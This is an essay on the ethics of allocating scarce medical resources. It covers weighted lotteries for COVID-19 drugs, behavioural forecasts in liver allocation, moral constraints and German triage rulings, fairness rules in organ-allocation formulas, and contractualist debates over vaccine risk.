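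Scanlon thought it a mistake to decide by lottery. Doggett quotes his argument that once a rescuer has taken everyone's claim fully into account and found one side stronger, there is no reason to hold one. Parfit added that a lottery only moves bad luck to somebody else. Both points have some force for a single rescue but less for a waiting list, where the same patient may repeatedly come a close second for a liver and never get one. A lottery would give that patient a real chance each time.

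A lottery sacrifices the fewest lives or years when the options would save nearly the same number. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* rejects Taurek's view but suggests that a coin toss may be better than automatically saving 1,000,001 people instead of 1,000,000. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses, according to *Lottery or Triage?*, a study of public preferences.

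Doctors in Pittsburgh ran a weighted lottery for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, in the spring of 2020. The 21 hospitals involved had 55 courses for 93 eligible patients over 24 days (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022, *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*). Staff set a baseline chance from the expected supply and demand. They raised it by 25% for essential workers and by another 25% for people from disadvantaged neighborhoods, and halved it for patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition. They later halved it for patients on ventilators too, when evidence emerged that the drug helped them less.

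When the baseline chance was 50%, a nurse's aide from a poor neighborhood had a 75% chance (0.5 × 1.5). A computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the aide won if it was 75 or lower. The table compares each group's average chance with what an unweighted lottery would have given it. The unweighted figures differ because the supply changed from week to week.

| Group | Unweighted lottery | Weighted lottery |
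|---|---|---|
| Essential workers | 47% | 60% |
| People from disadvantaged neighborhoods | 48% | 57% |
| People expected to die within a year | 42% | 26% |
| People on ventilators or similar support | 70% | 57% |

Only some of these weights fit Broome's account. Patients who would gain less arguably have weaker claims, which could justify the two reductions. A nurse's aide who returns to work helps other people, which is a reason to treat her but doesn't give her a stronger claim, unless society owes her something for the risks she took. *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) reports that the hospitals' principles also forbade refusing anyone because of age, disability or perceived quality of life. Length of life therefore counted only for patients with less than a year to live.

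Douglas White said that patients accepted the results even when they lost, according to The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?* (2020), but he led the project and was not a neutral observer. McCreary's slides include scripted answers for families who accused staff of rationing, playing God or treating them differently because of their race, so the hospitals at least expected some families to object.

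The same health system later used a lottery for an antibody that protected people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a first round with 450 doses for 10,834 people, in which residents of disadvantaged neighborhoods had two entries each. They made up 29% of the winners, compared with 17% in simulated lotteries without the extra entry. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, as many declined it or never answered the phone. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Fairer odds in the draw did little for people who did not trust the offer or could not take it up.

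### Which forecasts may count?

Whoever allocates livers, or better chances of getting one, must decide which facts about a patient's future affect the strength of their claim. How long a transplant lasts depends partly on what the patient does. Patients must take drugs for years to stop their immune systems from attacking the new organ, and *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* calls a return to drinking the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant.

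*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* surveyed 172 British adults, split at random into two groups. Both groups read about two patients waiting for one liver, one of whom was twice as likely as the other to reject it within six months. One group was told that this patient's immune system was primed to attack the liver, and the other that the patient was less likely to take the medication. In both versions, an algorithm made the prediction from a genetic test and was right 90% of the time. In the immune system group, 91.9% agreed that the lower-risk patient should have priority, compared with 69.8% in the medication group.

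The researchers see no moral difference between the two cases, since the liver is equally likely to fail. They base their argument on the benefit the liver would bring to someone else, not on punishment, and accept that blaming people for things they have not yet done is hard to justify. They also think behavior is predictable enough. One early model of harmful drinking after a transplant had a c-statistic of 0.69, close to the 0.7 they cite for the MELD score, which many countries use.

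A clinic cannot easily change a patient's immune system before the operation, but it can help people take their pills, with simpler prescriptions, reminders or treatment for depression. A forecast that a patient will miss doses therefore partly reflects how little help the patient will get. Ranking patients lower on that basis could penalize them for poor care, and those with the least support would lose out most often. The clinic should at least estimate what the risk would be with proper support.

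The 69.8% may also overstate public support for real predictions. Existing models are much less than 90% accurate, and a genetic test makes the prediction seem more biological than a doctor's guess about someone's character would.

Respondents also judged 13 factors that might affect priority. Large majorities would use the chance of survival (92.9%), future medication use (78.6%) and lower future drinking (76.5%). Most also favored counting life-years, youth and quality of life. Only 24.7% would use a prediction of lower future criminality, and 21.2% a prediction of greater contribution to society.

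Most of these answers fit the principle that a forecast may count if it changes how much good the liver would do the patient. A forecast that a patient will miss medication may count because missed doses would shorten the patient's life with the liver, but a forecast of burglary may not. The principle also excludes the judgments of social worth that discredited the Seattle committee. It does not fit the fair innings view, on which age affects a person's claim even when it makes no difference to what they gain. Most respondents also thought social disadvantage was irrelevant, although it gave patients in Pittsburgh a 25% better chance of treatment. This may be partly because the British respondents were considering livers, while the Pittsburgh committee was considering a disease that was killing poor people at higher rates.

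Drawing the line is harder in practice because medical data can reflect behavior. The original British liver score included whether a patient had hepatitis C, which can damage a new liver but is also more common among people who inject drugs. If patients with hepatitis C survive for less time, a model cannot separate the effect of the virus from that of drug use. A score with no behavioral inputs may therefore still rank some patients by how others with the same infection later behaved.

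## Are there things an allocation may never do, however many it saves?

Age, prognosis and likely behavior can all strengthen or weaken a patient's claim to a liver, and enough of one can outweigh another. But many people think some acts are wrong even when they would save more lives. The usual example is a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs and a healthy visitor whose organs could save all five. Killing the visitor would save five people and lose one, the same numbers as in Taurek's choice between giving a drug to David and giving it to five others. Yet most people who would give the drug to the five think the surgeon must not kill the visitor. If the constraint against killing is absolute, it would forbid killing the visitor even to save five thousand people.

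Some constraints forbid doing certain things to a person, such as killing them or removing the ventilator that keeps them alive. Others forbid choosing between people on certain grounds, such as race or disability. The broadest forbid weighing one life against another at all. People defend all of these by appealing to human dignity, but someone can accept the ban on killing and still rank patients by prognosis, so each kind of constraint needs its own argument.

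### Killing for organs

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The surgeon's plan clearly does this, since it cannot work without the visitor's body. Kant's argument protects beings who can reason about their own ends, which is partly why many people who think it protects the visitor still let shelters kill healthy dogs to make space.

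Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), started from the fact that people are separate. Someone can sensibly put up with a dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. If a visitor is killed for organs that save five patients, the visitor dies and other people live, and no larger being both bears the loss and receives the benefit. Nozick therefore treated rights as "side constraints," limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good.

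Catholics are taught the same conclusion on the grounds that life belongs to God. The Catechism forbids bringing about one person's death even to delay the deaths of others. If a healthy volunteer offered the surgeon their heart, Nozick's objection would no longer apply, but the Catholic one still would.

Nozick saw a puzzle in his own view. If killing one visitor would stop five other surgeons from each killing a visitor of their own, and these killings are so terrible, why forbid the one that would leave fewer of them? Samuel Scheffler pressed this objection in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), and it remains the hardest one to any constraint on action. The best reply is that the visitor has a right not to be killed, which would be worth little if it lapsed whenever killing was useful enough. This reply is convincing when five lives are at stake, but much less so when five million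 are. Nozick declined to say whether his constraints would hold in a catastrophe. Philosophers who think constraints give way at some very high number are called threshold deontologists.

### Taking back a ventilator

Reallocation is harder to judge. Suppose Karl is on a hospital's last ventilator and his chance of survival has fallen to 10%. Lena then arrives, with a 70% chance of survival on the ventilator and none without it. Karl will die if the staff give it to her. Among 100 such pairs, 70 people would survive with reallocation and 10 without it.

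The staff would not be using Karl as a means, because Lena would do just as well if he had never come to the hospital. The ventilator isn't his either. But the doctors would be ending a treatment that still gives him a chance, and he would die because of what they did. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government, concluded in March 2020 that doctors may not lawfully save one patient by stopping a treatment another still needs, although it thought the courts might excuse a doctor who did so in good conscience. Under New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, by contrast, hospitals were to reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours and withdraw ventilators from those who no longer met the criteria.

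A ban on reallocation favors patients who arrive first, even by an hour. It may also hurt patients with uncertain prospects, because doctors who can't take a ventilator back have a reason not to try one on them.

Many rabbinic authorities permit doctors to withhold a ventilator from a dying patient but not to remove one. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 similarly forbids stopping a continuous treatment but permits not starting the next round of an intermittent one. The committee that drafted the Act proposed putting ventilators on timers, so that ventilation would become a series of sessions and doctors could decline to begin another. If stopping a ventilator is killing, it is hard to see how a timer could change that, since the patient's prospects are the same. But the timer does change what the hospital has promised, and a patient who accepts a 48-hour trial has less reason to complain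 when it ends than one who was led to expect treatment for as long as it helped.

### Grounds that may not count

A hospital that refuses a patient because of race treats that patient as having a lower standing than others. Even a patient who would have come last on every acceptable ranking can object to this. The reason for the refusal makes it wrong, however many people the hospital saves by acting on that reason.

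Disability is a harder case because it can affect whether treatment works. Someone whose condition weakens the lungs may be less likely to survive pneumonia. A planner who ignored this would give some ventilators to people they were less likely to save, and more people would die, possibly including other disabled people. Defenders of the constraint usually answer that doctors may count a lower chance of surviving pneumonia, whatever its cause, but may not infer it from the disability itself.

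This answer protects disabled patients from prejudice, but accurate forecasts still give them a lower chance of treatment on average when their conditions reduce survival. That protection is enough if the constraint rests on respect, which a fair individual assessment satisfies, but not if it rests on equal access to treatment.

### Refusing to weigh lives

Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, but a person has dignity and no equivalent. If so, it makes no sense to say that two people are worth twice as much as one, or that someone with forty years left is worth more than someone with four. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, similarly teaches that one life does not set aside another. Under a related ruling, if attackers order a group of travelers to hand over one of their number to be killed, the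 travelers must refuse, even if all of them die, unless the attackers name someone.

The principle that lives cannot be weighed against each other is hard to follow strictly. A rescuer who could save either a smaller or a larger group would have to toss a coin, as Taurek proposed, and a health minister couldn't site ambulances where they would save the most people. People who invoke the principle usually mean something narrower, that each life counts the same whatever its length or quality. On that reading, a planner may count survivors but may not rank them by life-years.

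### A wrong or only a loss?

If a liver goes to Ben and Ada dies, Ada loses everything that the murdered visitor lost. But the surgeon took something that belonged to the visitor, while the liver belonged to neither Ada nor Ben. Ada is owed consideration on the same terms as everyone else. A committee that passed over her because it disliked her church would wrong her. A rule that took proper account of her claim would not wrong her, even though her loss is terrible.

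Ada could reply that the transplant system, unlike a passing stranger with a spare drug, controls the supply of organs, and that the law forbids her to buy one. These facts give the system stronger duties to her than a stranger would have, including the duty to explain its rules and correct its mistakes. But they can't give her a right to this liver, because they apply equally to Ben.

Mistakes are the difficult middle case. A patient who loses because of an honest error in a forecast seems unlucky. She has a stronger complaint if the people in charge knew that the forecast was skewed against patients like her, could have corrected it and didn't. A patient group criticized the five-year limit in the liver score before the scheme began, so on this view some young British patients may have been wronged by it, although nobody set out to harm them.

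If any comparison of prospects wrongs the loser, as people who reject all weighing of lives would say, then giving the liver to Ada because she is closest to death wrongs Ben, since that choice also relies on a forecast. To avoid wronging either of them, the hospital would have to use a queue or a lottery, or leave the liver unused. The Talmud records a dispute about two travelers in a desert with enough water for only one. Ben Petura taught that they should share it and both die, so that neither sees the other's death. Rabbi Akiva taught that the one who owns the water should drink it. Few people today side with Ben Petura, and Akiva's answer doesn't help with a donated liver, which neither patient owns.

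This is why most absolutists still need a way to choose. Bans on killing and on choosing by race or disability rule out some options, but Ada, Ben and Cora all remain eligible. A lottery would choose among them without a queue's bias toward the well connected. *Endstation Triage*, a German essay on the human rights dangers of prioritization, describes a New York hospital that drew lots for dialysis to prevent racist selection. One of the hospital's doctors admitted that it troubled him to turn away "deserving patients" while treating others whose lives he thought unhappy or antisocial. The lottery prevented his opinion of the patients from deciding who lived.

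### Hijacked aircraft

German courts have gone further than most in treating human dignity as an absolute limit. A German statute allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that the state would treat the passengers as mere objects by killing them as a means to save others.

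The judges rejected each of the arguments that supporters made for the law. They called the idea that passengers accept this risk when they board an "entirely preposterous fiction." Supporters also argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, but the judges answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however long it has left. The same reasoning would forbid killing a patient with one day to live for organs that could save five others. The judges accepted that the state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

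The claim that the passengers are used as a means is the weakest part of this reasoning. The air force would shoot down an empty airliner for the same purpose, so the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue, whereas the surgeon's plan depends on the visitor's organs. The court argues more persuasively that the passengers can do nothing to avoid the attack and that the state alone decides whether they will live. That objection applies whether or not the killing makes use of the people killed.

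The court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, since they could save themselves by giving up their plan. It left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state. The entire provision was void anyway, because the federal government had no power to enact it.

### Intensive care beds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people complained to the same court that parliament had done nothing to protect disabled patients if intensive care beds ran out. German doctors relied on guidelines from DIVI, an association of intensive care and emergency specialists, which based priority on a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. The guidelines treated frailty as a sign of poorer survival chances and referred doctors to a scale that scores people partly by how much daily help they need.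 Many disabled people need daily help but are no less likely to survive.

In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the court upheld the complaints of eight of the nine complainants and ordered parliament to act as soon as possible. It accepted short-term survival as a criterion because using it involves no judgment of what a life is worth. It objected to long-term survival because that criterion would regularly put people with shorter life expectancies last and would aim at "maximising human lifespans as such." The court also held that weighing life against life violates human dignity, but that parliament may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

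The distinction between short-term and long-term survival is less clear than the court made it sound. If doctors give each bed to the patient with an 80% chance instead of the one with a 20% chance, 80 patients survive per 100 beds, against 50 if they toss a coin. The court in effect allowed doctors to maximize the number of survivors, but not the number of years they live. That position is defensible and close to the narrower reading of the ban on weighing, but its defenders have to explain why surviving the illness matters and surviving the following year doesn't. The risk of prejudice is part of the explanation, since the judges heard evidence that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives. But even accurate long-term forecasts would count against people whose disabilities shorten their lives, and Germany's own transplant law tells allocators to consider the prospects of success as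 well as urgency.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, a legal note published in December 2025, the section applied to shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease and had these main rules:

- Doctors could consider only the patient's current and short-term chance of survival.
- They could not count disability, age or frailty.
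- They could not take treatment from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

Fourteen doctors challenged the section, with the support of the doctors' union Marburger Bund. In a decision published on November 4, 2025, the court declared the section void by six votes to two, finding that it restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession and that the federal government had no power to pass it. In 2006 the court had ruled on human dignity as well as on federal powers. This time it didn't go beyond the lack of federal power, so it is still unclear whether a ban on reallocation would survive a challenge on its merits.

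### What the states have done since

The duty to protect disabled patients still stands and has mostly fallen to Germany's sixteen states. *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a press release from the Bremen medical chamber, welcomed the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling as a victory for doctors' freedom to choose treatment. Two days later, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once.

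Berlin's government told a member of the state parliament in December that it wanted the same rules in all sixteen states, but it reported no draft or timetable, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). In June 2026, four and a half years after the court told parliament to hurry, the state health ministers agreed without a dissenting vote that a statute was necessary to prevent discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. Their minutes, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), show that they commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states could pass such a statute themselves or whether it would have to be federal after all. The opinion is also meant to include proposed wording.

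Disability organizations want the next statute to go further than the last one. In its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, Germany's disability council asks the states to keep the ban on reallocation, appoint patient representatives in hospitals and allow triage only after a formal declaration that the health system has collapsed. The council accepts survival of the acute illness as the sole criterion but rejects any comparison between patients who all have a real chance. A patient with a 20% chance of survival would then have as strong a claim as one with an 80% chance.

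This is closer to a true ban on weighing lives than the court's position, and it would lose more lives. On the figures above, choosing by coin toss would lose 30 lives per 100 beds. The loss falls to two or three when the chances are 60% and 55%, a gap that doctors probably couldn't measure reliably. The council's case is therefore strongest when patients' chances are similar and weak when they differ greatly. The paper doesn't specify how hospitals should choose among patients with equal claims. With reallocation also banned, many would probably fall back on the order of arrival.

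### American disability rules

In the United States, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services made similar demands of state triage plans during the pandemic. Tennessee agreed in 2020 to stop using long-term survival as a criterion. It also promised that hospitals would not take a patient's own ventilator to give to someone else, so that people who depend on ventilators would not be afraid to go to the hospital. This protection covered only patients who brought their own ventilators, while the German statute protected every patient whose treatment had begun.

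In 2024 the department issued a rule on value measures such as QALYs under the Rehabilitation Act, a federal disability law. It barred organizations that receive federal health funds from denying people treatment, or giving them unequal access to it, on the basis of any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This answers the double jeopardy objection. But the rule did not forbid counting the years of life gained, so people whose disabilities shorten their lives could still rank lower, which the German court wanted to prevent in intensive care.

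### How likely must a breach be?

Moral constraints are usually stated for cases where the facts are certain, but allocators are rarely certain. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise this as an objection to absolutism in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and who can be stopped only by being shot. Shooting may be permissible if the skier is acting deliberately, but an absolutist says it is wrong if the skier is innocent, however many people it would save. The problem is what the absolutist should do when the skier is probably, but not certainly, acting deliberately.

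An absolutist who refuses to shoot anyone who might be innocent may never shoot, because some chance of innocence always remains. The same reasoning would stop transplantation, because surgeons take hearts only from donors whom doctors have declared dead, and no test for death can be completely free of error.

The absolutist could instead permit shooting when the chance of innocence is below some threshold, say 5%. Now suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is above it. The absolutist must therefore permit each shot but forbid the pair, although the pair consists only of those two shots.

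The same thing happens with organ retrievals. Suppose one declaration of death in 10,000 is mistaken and the threshold for permissible risk is one in 1,000. Each retrieval is permissible on its own, but the combined risk passes the threshold at the eleventh. Over 10,000 retrievals, the chance that surgeons kill at least one living person is about 63%.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect individuals, so the risk should be measured separately for each person. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly shot, and absolutists reject adding risks across people. This is a good answer to the puzzle about the two skiers, but it also commits its defenders to accepting a policy that will almost certainly kill some innocent people, if each person's risk is small enough.

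Others tie the constraint to what a person knows or intends. A surgeon who removes a heart after a careful declaration of death doesn't intend to kill anyone, even if the declaration later proves wrong. This fits how most people judge the surgeon, but it could reward ignorance, because a hospital that skipped the tests would know less and have no worse intentions. The absolutist therefore needs a further rule about how carefully to check, which means weighing the burden of checking against the chance of error.

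A planner could also give a wrongful killing a large finite weight, say 1,000 lives, and multiply that weight by the probability of the killing. A retrieval with a one in 10,000 chance of killing the donor would then count as a loss of 0.1 lives, far less than the life it saves. This is a workable way to handle risk, but it abandons absolutism, because killing the healthy visitor would be right if it saved 1,001 people. Making the weight infinite restores the absolute rule but brings back the first problem, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss counts as an infinite loss.

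In 2006 the German court handled uncertainty differently, by considering who had created it. Pilots and cabin crew had told the judges that people on the ground could hardly ever know what was happening on board, which counted against shooting down a plane with passengers. If only the suspected attackers were on board, the judges thought these doubts mattered less, because the suspects could resolve them by turning away or landing. In the avalanche case, this suggests tolerating more error if the skier has ignored a warning. The reasoning doesn't help with organ donors, who have done nothing to create the doubt.

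### Reserved organs and bonus points

A computer program that allocates organs can include fairness as a fixed rule or as one weighted factor among others. Suppose there are 100 organs, and each would add 8 years to the life of a patient in group A or 6 years to the life of a patient in group B. Giving them all to group A adds 800 life-years. A rule that reserves 40 organs for group B adds 60 × 8 + 40 × 6 = 720 life-years, which is 10% less. Economists and engineers call this percentage loss the price of fairness.

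A bonus of 2 years for each group B patient can produce the same result as reserving 40 organs for the group. Every patient then scores 8, so the computer can give 40 organs to group B without lowering the total score. The bonus equals the number of life-years lost by reserving one more organ. In mathematical terms, it is the multiplier on the constraint that b is at least 40 when maximizing 8a + 6b, where a + b = 100.

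The two methods come apart when the forecasts change:

| Years gained per organ, A and B | Total with no fairness rule | Total with 40 organs reserved for B | Price of the rule | Organs for B with a 2-year bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 700 | 660 | 6% | 100 |
| 8 and 6 | 800 | 720 | 10% | Any number |
| 11 and 6 | 1,100 | 900 | 18% | 0 |

Under the rule, group B keeps its 40 organs however large the gap becomes, so more years of life are lost as the gap grows. Under the bonus, society gives up at most 2 years of life per organ, and group B gets nothing once the gap exceeds that. Real patients vary within each group, so group B's allocation would fall gradually as the gap grew instead of dropping from 100 organs to 0. Somebody who saw only one year's allocations couldn't tell which method had produced them.

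Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, who had defined the price of fairness in an earlier paper, proposed a method for allocating kidneys in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013). The method finds the allocation that adds the most life-years while meeting a chosen set of fairness rules, calculates how many life-years each rule gives up, and then fits a points formula that comes close to that allocation. With the same criteria and fairness rules as a proposal that American policymakers were considering, their formula gained 8% more life-years, so some of the loss that seemed to come from fairness came from a badly fitted formula. Relaxing some of the fairness rules raised the gain by as much as 30%, which is closer to the true loss from fairness. The fitted points can only approximate the rules, and someone has to refit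 them when the mix of patients changes.

The loss in transplants can also be small. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm's *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014) showed that, in a standard theoretical model with a large pool, giving priority to hard-to-match patients would reduce the total number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%.

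Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposed a rule for allocating livers that combines a fixed limit with maximization. Under the baseline settings, a patient with at least a 30% risk of dying within 90 days counts as being in catastrophic danger. The rule picks the recipient who leaves the fewest such patients waiting. If several candidates tie, it picks the one with the longest expected survival, after a deduction for uncertainty. Grace, whose MELD score of 25 meant a 12% risk, would fall below the 30% limit unless she needed dialysis.

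Lin tested the rule on American registry data by drawing 2,000 groups of ten compatible candidates and comparing its choices with those of MELD. The rule's recipients lived about three months longer on average over the first five years than MELD's. This is a gain in utility rather than benefit, because the figure leaves out what happened to the candidates the new rule passed over.

Lin presents the harm limit as non-negotiable, but the formal definition applies another test first. If one candidate's expected gain is larger than every other candidate's with 95% confidence, that candidate gets the liver and the harm limit isn't applied. A dying patient could therefore lose the liver to a healthier one whose advantage was small but well established. Such cases may be uncommon, because survival forecasts are seldom precise enough to pass the test, and Lin's ranking of the whole registry does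 put catastrophic danger first. But more precise forecasts would pass the test more often, which would weaken the protection.

The 30% figure came from the data, where it roughly matched the most endangered quarter of the patients studied. Raising it increased survival after transplants but also let the rule pass over more urgent patients, and Lin suggests that policymakers choose a point along that trade-off. Once they have chosen, the rule cannot place a healthier patient above the limit, however large the gain, unless that gain passes the confidence test. But policymakers would still have set the limit by weighing lives against years, which an absolutist would refuse to do.

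## What do vaccination programmes show about risking a few to protect many?

A vaccination programme can lead to deaths in two ways. The vaccine may fatally injure a few of the people who receive it, or there may be too few doses, so that some people catch the disease while they wait. Public debate often confuses these problems, especially during an epidemic, but they are independent, since a larger supply would not make a vaccine safer.

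Vaccination differs from organ transplantation in three ways. Doctors can seldom tell beforehand which child a vaccine will harm, whereas transplant staff know which patients they are passing over. A dose of vaccine may protect the recipient's family and neighbors as well as the recipient, while a liver helps the person who receives it. Manufacturers can make more vaccine, so someone at the back of the queue in January may get a dose in June.

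### One million children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless the government acts, and the government can produce only one vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out three options and scores full health as 10, life with one paralyzed leg as 8 and death as 0.

| | What happens | Expected value for a child |
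|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralyzed | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed; 1,000 known children, whose genes make the vaccine useless, die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

The expected value of Vaccine 2 is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, so a parent who cared only about one child would choose it over Vaccine 1. Vaccine 3 also averages 9.99, so someone who simply adds up benefits has no reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3. Most people, however, would feel worse about choosing Vaccine 3, which leaves 1,000 named children to die.

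Frick and Rüger are both contractualists, meaning they accept Scanlon's test that an action must be justifiable to each person. They compare people's complaints one at a time and look for the option that leaves the strongest complaint as weak as possible, but they disagree about when to measure the complaints.

On the ex ante view, which Frick defends, a complaint depends on a person's prospects before the outcome is known. A 0.1% chance of death under Vaccine 2 gives a weaker complaint than certain paralysis under Vaccine 1, and certain death under Vaccine 3 gives the strongest. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. On the ex post view, a complaint depends on what actually happens to people. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses Vaccine 2, and each of them loses as much as a child who dies under Vaccine 3, so Vaccine 1 is better than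 both.

Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. If she were the only child at risk, her doctor should give her Vaccine 2, because it offers her the best prospects. The same is true of every other child, so choosing Vaccine 2 for everybody just repeats the best choice for Ann a million times. Afterwards the government can tell every family, including the bereaved, that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had.

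Another problem with the ex post view is that it seems to forbid flying, since debris will eventually hit somebody on the ground, and vaccination against any nonfatal disease if the vaccine very rarely kills. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, raises a stranger problem with an example in which a chemical in the water would save all 40 million Californians from losing a little finger but give each a one in 40 million chance of death. The chance that at least one person dies is 63% across the state but about 1% in a county of 450,000. The ex post view may therefore forbid the state to use the chemical while permitting every county to use it, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

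### Victims nobody can name

Rüger objects to Frick by changing one detail of Vaccine 3. A test has identified the 1,000 children whose genes make the vaccine useless, but the computer system fails before anyone reads the results. Those children will still die if given this vaccine. But since nobody knows who they are, each child's chance of dying is again 0.1% as far as anyone can tell, and the expected value is again 9.99. Frick must now permit a vaccine that he ruled out when the list was readable, and Rüger thinks a computer failure can't make that difference.

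The same ex ante reasoning can also favour letting someone be killed. In one imagined case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. He will either kill the hostage behind the ordinary glass or shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured by flying splinters. On a scale where death is 0 and an unharmed life is 10, disfigurement leaves a hostage at 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (25/26 × 10) and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then tells a rescuer to let one hostage die to spare the rest from scars, the kind of trade contractualism was meant to prevent.

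Frick considered a similar case, in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He would tell each family that the government can justifiably limit what it spends on finding out, and that within those limits the vaccine was very likely to help their child. This is a reasonable answer when the limits are real, but it doesn't help with the opaque boxes, where we are ignorant only by accident and one person is already certain to die.

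Steuwer distinguishes chance from ignorance. If a child's genes already determine that the vaccine will fail, that child is doomed and has a full-strength complaint, whether or not anyone can read the genes. If the failure depends on a truly random event, the child who dies was unlucky but had an excellent chance of surviving. Steuwer would therefore reject Rüger's version of Vaccine 3 but accept Vaccine 2, provided that its failures are random.

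A wartime story that Steuwer takes from Anatol Rapoport supports the distinction. Pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Commanders could have sent half of them on one-way flights with more bombs and less fuel, and spared the other half. Out of every 100 pilots, 50 would have lived instead of 25, but the base rejected the plan. Rapoport could not vouch for the story, though many people share the reaction it describes.

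The weakness of Steuwer's view is that doctors often don't know why a vaccine harms one child and not another. If most rare reactions turn out to have a hidden cause in the patient's body, the view will forbid nearly everything the ex post view does. Steuwer replies that doctors often have some evidence about the mechanism and should let it influence them.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two sides by counting both the harm that people suffer and the risks they live under. Suikkanen also raises an older objection to the ex ante view, that a rule conscripting a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since the research would help all and the chance of selection would be tiny. Frick answers that every step of a policy must be justifiable when someone takes it. Once the lottery has picked the subjects,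 nobody can justify the experiment to them. Vaccination passes this test because doctors never inject a child knowing that the vaccine will kill that child.

Zameska (2025) distinguishes people who certainly exist from people who may not in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone carries the same risk of a death as destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska thinks a contractualist should destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because there may be nobody inside who is owed a justification. This gives some support to favoring identified patients over hypothetical future ones, but it cannot settle Frick's case, where all one million children exist.

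### What a better test changes

In Frick's view, better prediction can change what is permissible. In the table, Vaccine 2 would still kill 1,000 of the million children, but a test can narrow them down to a smaller group, and everyone outside it is safe. The government still has to give all the children the same vaccine, and the alternative, Vaccine 1, would leave each child outside the group 2 points worse off.

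| Children whom the test flags | Their risk of death | Their expected value with Vaccine 2 | Compared with Vaccine 1 | Frick's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no test) | 0.1% for all | 9.99 | Gain 1.99 | Vaccine 2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9 | Gain 1 | Vaccine 2 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 7.5 | Lose 0.5 | Vaccine 2 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 5 | Lose 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | Lose 8 | Vaccine 1 |

The same 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 in every row. If the test flags 10,000 children, Vaccine 2 still gives every child better prospects than Vaccine 1. If it flags 4,000, those children would do better with Vaccine 1, but they lose less from Vaccine 2 than the others would lose from paralysis. The choice switches to Vaccine 1 once the test can narrow the group to fewer than 2,500 children, each with a risk of death above 40%.

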